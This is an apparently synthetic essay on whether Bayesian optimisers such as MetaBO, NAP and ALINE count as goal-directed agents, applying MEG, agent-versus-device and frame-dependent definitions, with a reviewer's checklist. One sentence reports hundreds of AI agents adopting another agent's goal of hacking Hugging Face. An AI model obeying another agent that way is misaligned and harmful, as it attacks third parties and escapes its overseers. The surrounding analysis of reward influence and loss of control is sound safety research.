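A selector that always picks the single best of 100 candidates, as judged by the stated utility, scores ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. This corresponds to odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the goal over random choice. The calculation uses only the choices, so a formula and a network that always pick the same candidates get the same score.

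How the program uses the scores can matter more than how it computes them. In the earlier example, MetaBO's network gave three candidates scores of 2, 1 and 0. With those scores as the utility, the selector reaches 0.27 nats during training, when it draws a candidate at random with probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. In use, the network has the same weights but the selector always picks the candidate with the highest score, and the figure rises to ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

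MEG can also compare possible goals. Expected improvement picks candidate B over candidate A, although B's mean is 0.2 lower. Suppose the selector is equally often given a second pair with the same two means, but a standard deviation of 0.1 for both candidates. In that pair, it picks the candidate with the higher mean. If the stated goal is a high outcome on the next trial, no value of β predicts both choices better than a coin toss, so MEG is zero. If the goal is improvement on the best result so far, a large β predicts both choices and MEG is 0.69. Testing only A and B would not distinguish these goals, because MEG gives the same score for reliably minimising a utility as for reliably maximising it, so the goal of a high outcome would also score 0.69.

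MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has zero goal-directedness towards anything it cannot affect. A surrogate model whose predictions nobody acts on therefore has zero goal-directedness towards making a strong alloy. But in an optimisation loop, its predictions affect which alloy the laboratory makes next.

Suppose that the surrogate outputs 100 means, each one of a million possible values, and the program tries the candidate with the highest mean. Every list of means with the same candidate at the top leads to the same trial, and about one list in 100 has that candidate at the top. The goal of a high outcome therefore predicts the surrogate's list only 100 times better than chance, which again gives 4.6 nats. The goal of accuracy predicts one exact list, so an accurate surrogate scores 100 × ln 1,000,000, or about 1,382 nats. By this measure, the goal of accuracy explains the predictions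 far better than the goal of a high outcome. A joint model such as NAP could still have a small bias that increases its rewards, because accuracy would explain nearly all of its output even with that bias.

MacDermott and colleagues measured MEG only in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares in which a simulated agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they made the agent's choices more random, the score fell towards zero. They also enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The optimal policy's score for the stated goal fell from 37.8 to between 17 and 21, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of a purpose. When they searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy still headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal explained this better.

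The same effect should appear in optimisation. If 50 of 100 candidates are equally good and the rest are worse, a selector that always picks one of the 50 scores at most ln 2, however sophisticated it is.

MEG depends heavily on the choice of goal. Any selector with no randomness gets the maximum score if the goal is to make exactly the choices it makes. MacDermott and colleagues accept this and recommend looking at effects on the world instead of the actions themselves. They treat a score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score may only mean that the researcher tested the wrong goal. Scores can also change when a system meets unfamiliar situations, so a developer should measure MetaBO's score both inside and outside its training range.

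A basic version of this test would be easy to run on an optimiser. At each trial, the developer records the expected improvement of every candidate and which one the network picks, then finds the β that best predicts those picks. A high score would mean that the network largely follows the one-step formula, while a low score could mean that it plans further ahead, has another goal or chooses badly. Measuring MEG for a goal that covers the whole run is much harder, because the developer must work out the best choices over all the remaining trials.

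### A goal or a mechanism

Predicting better than chance is a low standard, because a short mechanical rule might predict the same choices better still. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two kinds of explanation directly. A device description states which output follows from each input, while an agent description states the goal that the outputs serve. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

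P(agent) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the goal-based descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device descriptions. In the general version, each additional bit of length halves a description's weight, so short explanations count for more.

Orseau and colleagues tested whether a moving object in a grid world was better described as an agent or a device. An agent's possible goals were four coloured balloons, while a device reacted only to the square in front of it and its last move. When the object went straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds strongly favoured a device. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

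A thermostat is a borderline case because a description of its mechanism, "start heating if the temperature is below the setting", is about as short as a description of its goal, "keep the temperature close to the setting". Expected improvement is borderline for the same reason. Its mechanism is to compute the expected gain and take the highest value, and its goal is to maximise the expected gain from the next trial.

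A trained network, by contrast, can be easier to describe by its goal than by its mechanism. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network reacts to each position without searching ahead, but its goal of winning is much easier to state than its long list of weights. MetaBO's network has about 122,000 weights for a problem with two inputs, while its goal, low regret on a certain family of functions, takes one sentence to state. Under this definition, unlike the earlier ones, replacing the formula with a network clearly makes the selector look more like an agent.

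But the mechanical description doesn't have to list the weights. A short formula might predict most of the network's choices. Suppose the formula gives each actual choice a probability of 0.6 and an equally short goal-based description gives it 0.7. After 100 choices, the odds in favour of the goal-based description are (0.7 / 0.6)¹⁰⁰, or about five million to 1. If the formula predicted slightly better, the same calculation would favour classifying the network as a device. Nobody has published this comparison for MetaBO.

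Whether MetaBO counts as an agent could also change without any change in its network. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) reports a related definition, under which something is not an agent if a short formula describes its behaviour. By that definition, MetaBO would stop being an agent once a search like FunBO's found a short program that makes the same choices.

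Kenton and colleagues raise two further problems. If a system makes only one simple choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that referring to a goal cannot shorten it. The method also relies only on what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

Neither problem is serious for an optimiser that developers can test repeatedly. Thirty choices, each from 100 candidates, can provide up to 138 nats of evidence. A selector that always starts in the middle of the range will look purposeful if the best input happens to be there, but testing it with the optimum elsewhere will show that this was a coincidence.

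A more basic difficulty is that a device can contain a planner. Orseau and colleagues note that if every computer program counts as a possible device, one of them takes a goal and works out the best action. Any agent can then be described as a device, and that description is longer than its description as an agent only by the length of this program, so the evidence for agency can never exceed a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. The observer chooses how strong the penalty is, and the paper presents the resulting probability as subjective.

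### Goals chosen at run time and goals of one's own

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (October 2026) describes an agent partly in terms of a goal specification, a memory and a component that generates policies. Its definition depends on when a system determines its course of action. A robot that follows a predefined path is not an agent under this definition, because nothing generates its path at run time in pursuit of a goal.

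This definition excludes a selector that always tries the input where a GP with a fixed kernel is most uncertain, since the outcomes never change its sequence of trials. Expected improvement and MetaBO both choose each trial based on the results so far. But neither takes a goal as an input, so someone who wants a different goal has to rewrite the expected improvement formula or retrain MetaBO's network. ALINE fits the definition better, because its users specify which predictions or parameters it should improve. The paper that gives this definition calls it a conceptual decomposition, not a formal model, and leaves open exactly what it means to satisfy a goal.

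*A Matter of Time* (2026) sets a much stricter standard, based on biology. A living system's most basic goal is to go on existing, and it generates that goal itself, so a goal assigned by a designer is not enough. Even having such a self-generated goal is not yet agency in the paper's strong sense. No optimiser comes close to meeting this standard, because neither a formula nor a network has to find good inputs to go on existing.

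For safety, this standard excludes too much. *Math for AI safety* points out that in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site. Agents can evidently do harm by pursuing a goal that came from outside them. The biological definition may explain what is special about organisms, but a laboratory needs to know what its selector will do with the goal its developers gave it.

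### The choice of frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that no definition can avoid such choices. It starts from a standard philosophical account in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. The paper argues that the observer must make a decision before checking each of these four conditions, and it calls these decisions together a reference frame.

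One can draw the boundary between an agent and its environment in different places. In a system that uses a neural network, the boundary can include every layer or only the last few. In NAP, a boundary around the whole transformer includes both the predictions and the choices, while a boundary around the final acquisition layers makes the shared layers part of the environment. Citing earlier work, Abel and colleagues point out that even the best policy can depend on where the boundary lies.

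The argument about the source of action relies on Kenton and colleagues' finding that the choice of variables determines whether a causal model contains an agent. Goals are also hard to identify, because behaviour can fit trivial ones. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. An observer therefore needs a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. MacDermott and colleagues exclude goals about the system's own actions, while Orseau and colleagues favour short descriptions.

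A frozen selector adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, because new results lead it to choose different trials. It does not adapt if the rule connecting inputs to outputs has to change, because the same data always lead to the same choice. Both definitions treat expected improvement and a trained network alike, so the choice of definition can determine whether both count as agents or neither does.

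Some frames can still be better than others, and reasonable frames can agree. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet drivers and the police can agree on how fast a car is going. A list of random settings printed before the experiment is not an agent in any frame a laboratory would have reason to use. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument without a formal proof, and they say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. One candidate they mention is Dennett's idea of choosing the description most useful for explaining or predicting the system.

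Two engineers who disagree about whether MetaBO is an agent may have different boundaries in mind. If one means the frozen weights and the other means the complete run, Kenton and colleagues' definition can support both. An engineer should examine the complete run to judge whether the optimiser will cope with a new machine, but has to examine the weights and the process that produced them to learn what reinforcement learning has put into the network.

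## Applying every test to the same designs

Different tests can classify the same optimiser differently, so the table compares their results to show which designs they disagree on. A "summary" is the predicted mean and uncertainty of one candidate at a time, and a selector's "origin" is whatever produced it, such as a training run. The OptFormer row covers the case where the program carries out the move the network predicts.

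| Design | Selector's input | Plans past the next trial | Seeks | Predictor free of rewards | Selection rule readable | Agent if its origin counts | Goal or mechanism shorter | Goal set at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP with expected improvement | Summary | No | Outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through people | Tie | No |
| Iwata's kernel | Summary | Perhaps, through the kernel | Outcomes | No | Yes | Yes, through training | Goal, if the kernel counts | No |
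| MetaBO | Summary, location, time | Trained to | Outcomes | Yes | No | Yes, through training | Probably goal | No |
| NAP | All past trials | Trained to | Outcomes | No | No | Yes, through training | Probably goal | No |
| ALINE | All past trials | Trained to | Information | No | No | Yes, through training | Probably goal | Yes |
| Prediction-only network with expected improvement | Summary | No | Outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through people | Tie | No |
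| OptFormer | All past trials, in order | As far as its sources did | Its sources' aims | Yes | No | Yes, through its sources | Depends on its sources | Partly |

The table leaves out two tests that each give the same result for all seven designs. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, no selector is an agent once its formula or weights are fixed. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a high score to any selector that reliably picks good candidates.

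Bengio and colleagues (2026) describe a similar sign of intention, which is that a system reliably reaches an outcome that undirected behaviour would almost never reach. Every good optimiser shows this sign. A random search of ten trials has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one of the best 1 per cent of inputs, so ten such searches would all succeed only about once in 16 billion attempts. On an easy problem, a GP with expected improvement can find these inputs as reliably as NAP can.

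### Where the verdicts split

A GP with expected improvement and a prediction-only network with the same rule get the same result on every test, so replacing the GP with a transformer does not by itself turn a predictor into an agent under any of them. NAP is at the other extreme, because rewards shaped both its predictions and its choices, and nobody can read its selection rule.

The tests give the most conflicting results for MetaBO and Iwata's kernel. Rewards trained only the selector in MetaBO and only the predictor in Iwata's design. If the only test is whether a design used reinforcement learning, the two belong together. Testing for a readable rule groups Iwata's kernel with the textbook method, while testing for predictions free of rewards puts MetaBO there instead. Maraval and colleagues sort earlier methods by the part each one adapts. They class Iwata's kernel as a learned surrogate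 without a learned acquisition function, which is accurate but omits that the surrogate was trained on rewards.

How OptFormer is classified depends on the program that uses it. The network predicts outcomes as well as moves, and when Maraval and colleagues compared it with NAP on the HPO-B benchmark, they chose its trials by expected improvement. Used this way, it belongs with the prediction-only network, because the final choice comes from a readable formula. Its results were close to NAP's, which is evidence that its predictions work well with a fixed rule, but only weak evidence about imitation alone.

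Adding up the results across the columns would not settle these cases, because the tests overlap. A network trained on rewards, for example, usually has an unreadable rule as well. Anyone could also change the total by adding another test of the same property.

### Two networks with the same choices

Suppose a developer trains one network on rewards, then trains a second to reproduce the first network's scores on millions of inputs. If the copy is perfect, both networks choose the same trial in every situation, although only the first received a reward gradient. Calling the first an agent and the second a predictor would then seem arbitrary.

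The standard definition from decision theory supports this objection. Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025 that an agent is rational under this definition if it acts as though it has beliefs and preferences and maximises expected utility. Only behaviour matters, so the two networks must get the same verdict.

In this example, the training test can also give the network and its copy the same verdict if the reviewer traces the copy's origin, because the copy learned its scores from a network trained with rewards. If reviewers examined only the last training run, a developer could avoid an unwelcome verdict by copying the network.

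Tracing does not help if the two networks have unrelated origins. One might arrive at expected improvement by learning from rewards, while the other learns by copying the formula. If they agree on every possible input, they will behave identically as long as their weights stay fixed. The objection succeeds in that case, because a laboratory that knew this would have no reason to prefer either network.

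But a laboratory can check for complete agreement only if the selector receives few numbers. On a problem with two inputs and a fixed budget of 30 trials, MetaBO's network receives two predictions, two coordinates and the trial number. Testing 100 values of each of the first four at every trial number would take three billion evaluations, or about 50 minutes at a million a second. A transformer that reads 20 past trials, each with six settings and an outcome, receives 140 numbers. Testing 100 values of each would take 10²⁸⁰ evaluations.

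For the transformer, the developer has to rely on samples. If two selectors agree on 3,000 independent test cases, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.1 per cent of cases of that kind. The figure does not apply to other kinds of case. For example, NAP ignores the order of past trials, whereas OptFormer's positional encoding makes it sensitive to order, so the two could agree on a set of recorded runs but disagree when the trials within each run are shuffled.

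How a network was trained also determines how a developer can check it on unfamiliar inputs. If it was trained to copy expected improvement, the developer can compare its outputs with the formula. There is no formula to compare against for a network trained on rewards, and the only reference would be the best choices over a whole run.

### Shrinking the reward's share

NAP's training objective, J + λL, leads to another argument that the boundary is arbitrary. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ changes only its scale:

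wJ + (1 − w)L, with w = 1 / (1 + λ)

Here w is the reward's share of the objective, which is 1 for NAP-RL, which has no prediction term, and ½ for NAP itself. If λ were 99, the share would be 1 per cent, and larger values would bring it arbitrarily close to zero. If NAP is on one side of the boundary and a network with no reward is on the other, the boundary must lie between them, and 1 per cent seems no better a place for it than 2 per cent. Maraval and colleagues describe their ablation as a simple way of tuning λ, but it includes no value above 1, so nobody has measured what happens as the share falls below ½.

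The argument is right about thresholds above zero. Such thresholds also depend on the units of measurement, although a share of zero is zero in any units. With λ = 9, the reward's share is 10 per cent, but recording outcomes in units ten times smaller would raise its effective share to 10/19, or about 53 per cent. The same project would therefore pass or fail a 20 per cent limit depending on its units.

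Another problem with the argument is that NAP's two outputs have separate final layers, so it can't be treated as a single object. The prediction term L trains the shared layers and the layers that produce predictions, but the final layers that produce acquisition scores learn only from J, however large λ is. Shrinking the reward's share therefore protects the predictions, but the selector still learns from rewards. This moves the design towards PreNAP, which has a frozen predictor and a reward-trained selector, rather than towards a network with a fixed rule. If the share is exactly zero, the acquisition layers keep their random starting weights, so the developer needs another way to choose trials.

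In a real training run the change would be more gradual. Maraval and colleagues shorten any gradient longer than 0.5. Suppose λ is 99 and the gradients of J and L both have length 1. After shortening, the reward contributes a step of only about 0.005, so the acquisition layers would learn slowly and might end close to where they started. The selector would be poorly trained, but its training signal would still come from rewards.

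### Whether zero differs in kind

For the predictor, it remains to be shown that a reward weight of zero differs from a very small one. Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue this as follows. Suppose two networks predict equally well, and the training objective scores the first higher only because its answers lead to better outcomes. If the outcomes were swapped, the objective would have to score the second higher. An objective that treats the outcomes symmetrically cannot reverse its ranking this way, so an objective that rewards outcomes is not symmetric.

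The formal version of the argument covers only future events, but the same reasoning works for training functions drawn from a GP with a mean of zero, where every function is as likely as its mirror image. Suppose one joint model looks for peaks, and a second treats each outcome as if its sign were reversed and so looks for troughs. Their predictions are mirror images, and L is the same for both. If the best outcome averages 1.5 for the first and 0.3 for the second, adding a reward with weight ε separates them by 1.2ε, so the objective is symmetric only if ε is exactly zero.

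The gap shrinks smoothly with ε, however, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their exact requirement may need relaxing. The effect of a small violation depends on how strongly training amplifies it. Suppose training produces each network with probability proportional to exp(1000 × objective), and the rewards of equally accurate networks differ by at most 1. A reward with weight ε can then multiply the share of networks with a particular bias by up to exp(1000ε).

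| Reward weight ε | Largest possible increase | Upper limit if one network in a billion had the bias before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | One in a billion |
| 0.001 | 2.7 | About three in a billion |
| 0.01 | About 22,000 | About 22 in a million |
| 0.1 | More than 10⁴³ | No useful limit |

A small reward weight may be harmless, but nobody can tell from the weight alone. If the weight is zero, the reward adds nothing, however strong the amplification is.

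The test concerns the influence of consequences, so the use of a reward in training does not decide the result. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested building their predictor with GFlowNets, networks that learn to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. Suppose the reward for a theory is its prior probability multiplied by the likelihood of the data, and three theories have rewards in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. A well-trained GFlowNet produces them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, which are the correct Bayesian probabilities. The data are fixed, so what happens when someone uses a theory cannot change its reward.

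ALINE is harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues also proposed in 2025 that a goal-directed agent breaks a prior symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another. Reversing the sign of every outcome leaves ALINE's reward unchanged, because mirrored predictions give the mirrored results the same probability as the originals. ALINE therefore has no preference between high and low outcomes. But Huang and colleagues reward it for what its chosen experiments reveal, which violates the ban on training with consequences.

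### Borderline cases and ambiguous words

The sorites paradox is an old example of moving from "no sharp threshold" to "no real difference". If removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then a single grain seems to be a heap. Philosophers generally reject this conclusion but disagree about where the reasoning fails. Timothy Williamson argues that a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it is. Others say that "this is a heap" can be partly true. Supervaluationists, including Kit Fine, count a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line.

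On all these views, some cases are clear. Suppose the units are fixed and the acceptable limits on the reward's share lie between 1 and 20 per cent. A share of 50 per cent exceeds every limit and a share of zero exceeds none, so only shares within that range, such as 5 per cent, are borderline.

Rewards definitely trained MetaBO's selector and not its predictor, so MetaBO isn't borderline in this sense. People disagree about it because "agent" can refer to either part or to the whole system, which makes the word ambiguous as well as vague. Writers can remove the ambiguity by saying which they mean, without setting a finer threshold.

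Accepting every test as a way to draw the line would also fail to make "agent" a useful term. All seven designs are agents if a selector's origin counts, but none is if only the frozen selector counts, so no design would be clearly an agent or clearly not one. A reviewer therefore has to set some tests aside and needs a reason for doing so.

### A predictor without goals inside a loop with one

A program that always tries the most promising candidate pursues high outcomes, even if its predictor has no goal. Bengio and colleagues accepted this in 2025, using the example of a language model trained only to model the distribution of human text. A program can put a goal into the model's input at each step and then act on what a person with that goal would probably have written.

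They also argued that a goal-directed system needs a persistent state to keep track of its goal. A prediction-only network has no memory between queries, but the optimisation loop records its progress in the dataset, and its selection code keeps the goal the same from one trial to the next.

If the boundary is drawn around the whole loop, all seven designs pursue something, so this verdict doesn't help in choosing between them. The goal's location still matters because it determines how people can change the goal. Suppose a laboratory that has been looking for the strongest alloy now wants one with a strength as close as possible to 5 units. With a GP or a prediction-only network, a programmer can write a new formula and apply it to the same predictions. In MetaBO and NAP, the preference for high outcomes is in the weights. The laboratory could replace each outcome y with −|y − 5| and keep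 the network, but the resulting functions may be quite unlike those the network was trained on, so the laboratory might have to retrain it.

Some failures do belong to the loop as a whole. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that searching an overconfident model for the best policy can find "false treasures" that exist only in the model. The search is harmful only because of the model's errors, which might themselves be harmless if nobody acted on its highest predictions. Their 2026 safety result applies to a single predictor, and they leave open whether it still holds when several interact. A laboratory with one surrogate for a drug's strength and another for its toxicity could not assume that separate safety arguments for the two also hold for the pair.

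### Choosing a line for a purpose

The purpose of a review can justify setting tests aside. For example, an auditor may want to know whether training could have put a hidden preference into the predictions. It is then principled to separate designs by whether rewards influenced the predictor at all, because the auditor needs to compare the predictor with a copy trained without rewards only if rewards influenced it. This puts MetaBO's GP and the textbook method on one side, and Iwata's kernel and NAP on the other.

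Predicting failures calls for a different distinction, between designs that rely on a family of training problems and designs that are fitted to the problem at hand. MetaBO did badly far from its training functions, but so did Nguyen and Grover's transformer, which had learned only to predict. This distinction separates the GP from the prediction-only network, even though the two get the same result on every test in the table.

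Someone deciding whether to connect a system to laboratory equipment needs to consider what harm a trial could do. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a narrow agent, such as one that only operates a drug-discovery robot, might be safe to run if its limited capabilities kept the risk of losing control small enough. A reward-trained selector may be acceptable if every available setting is harmless, while expected improvement may be unacceptable if some candidates are explosive.

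A purpose is a weak defence of a line if people can choose the purpose afterwards to fit the line they wanted. A reviewer can guard against this by stating the purpose first and checking that designs on either side of the line differ measurably. For the auditor's line, the reviewer could compare calibration on the trials the selector chose. If reward-trained predictors were as well calibrated as the others across many designs, the auditor would have less reason to draw the line there.

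### Reviewing a new design

A reviewer can ask these questions in order:

1. What decision will the review inform, and what could a single trial damage? If one trial could injure someone, the system needs a separate safety check whatever the other answers are.
2. What turns the network's output into the next trial? If it is readable code, the reviewer can audit the goal there. If it is a set of trained weights, the reviewer should treat the selector as a learned policy and ask what it learned from.
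3. Which training signals can change which weights? If the results of the selector's choices can change the predictor, it is not free of rewards, however small their weight. Freezing the predictor before any reward training changes this verdict, but reducing the weight does not.
4. Where did the training targets, the prior and the final saved version come from? A network that copies a reward-trained selector should get the same verdict as the original. If the developer chose the saved version by regret, results influenced the network even without a reward gradient.
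5. How does the system behave on unfamiliar functions and shuffled histories? Poor results should change the forecast of where it will fail, but they do not change the answers about its training.
6. What will people update after deployment? Refitting the surrogate for accuracy leaves the verdict alone. Fine-tuning it to lower regret sends the reviewer back to the third question.

The size of the network should not affect how a design is classified. NAP has about 15 million weights and OptFormer about 250 million, but we can't tell from these counts how either was trained.

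Developers can answer the third question by running one training update twice from the same weights and data, once with the reward-based loss and once without it. If the predictions differ, the reward-based loss can change the predictor. They first switch off any limit on the combined length of the gradients, because under such a limit a large reward gradient could shorten the predictor's step and make the predictions differ even if the predictor and selector shared no weights. Because the data are fixed, the test misses any influence the selector has by choosing the predictor's training data, as ALINE's does, so the reviewer has to ask about that separately.

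Suppose a vendor offers a transformer "trained only to predict" that chooses trials by expected improvement. The code confirms both claims, but the vendor saved 64 versions during training and kept the one with the lowest regret on validation problems. Like the tuning of PFNs4BO's prior, this is a small breach, so the reviewer should record it and ask the vendor to choose a version by predictive accuracy instead. If the vendor later fine-tunes the network to lower regret, the design belongs with Iwata's kernel, even though it still chooses trials by expected improvement.
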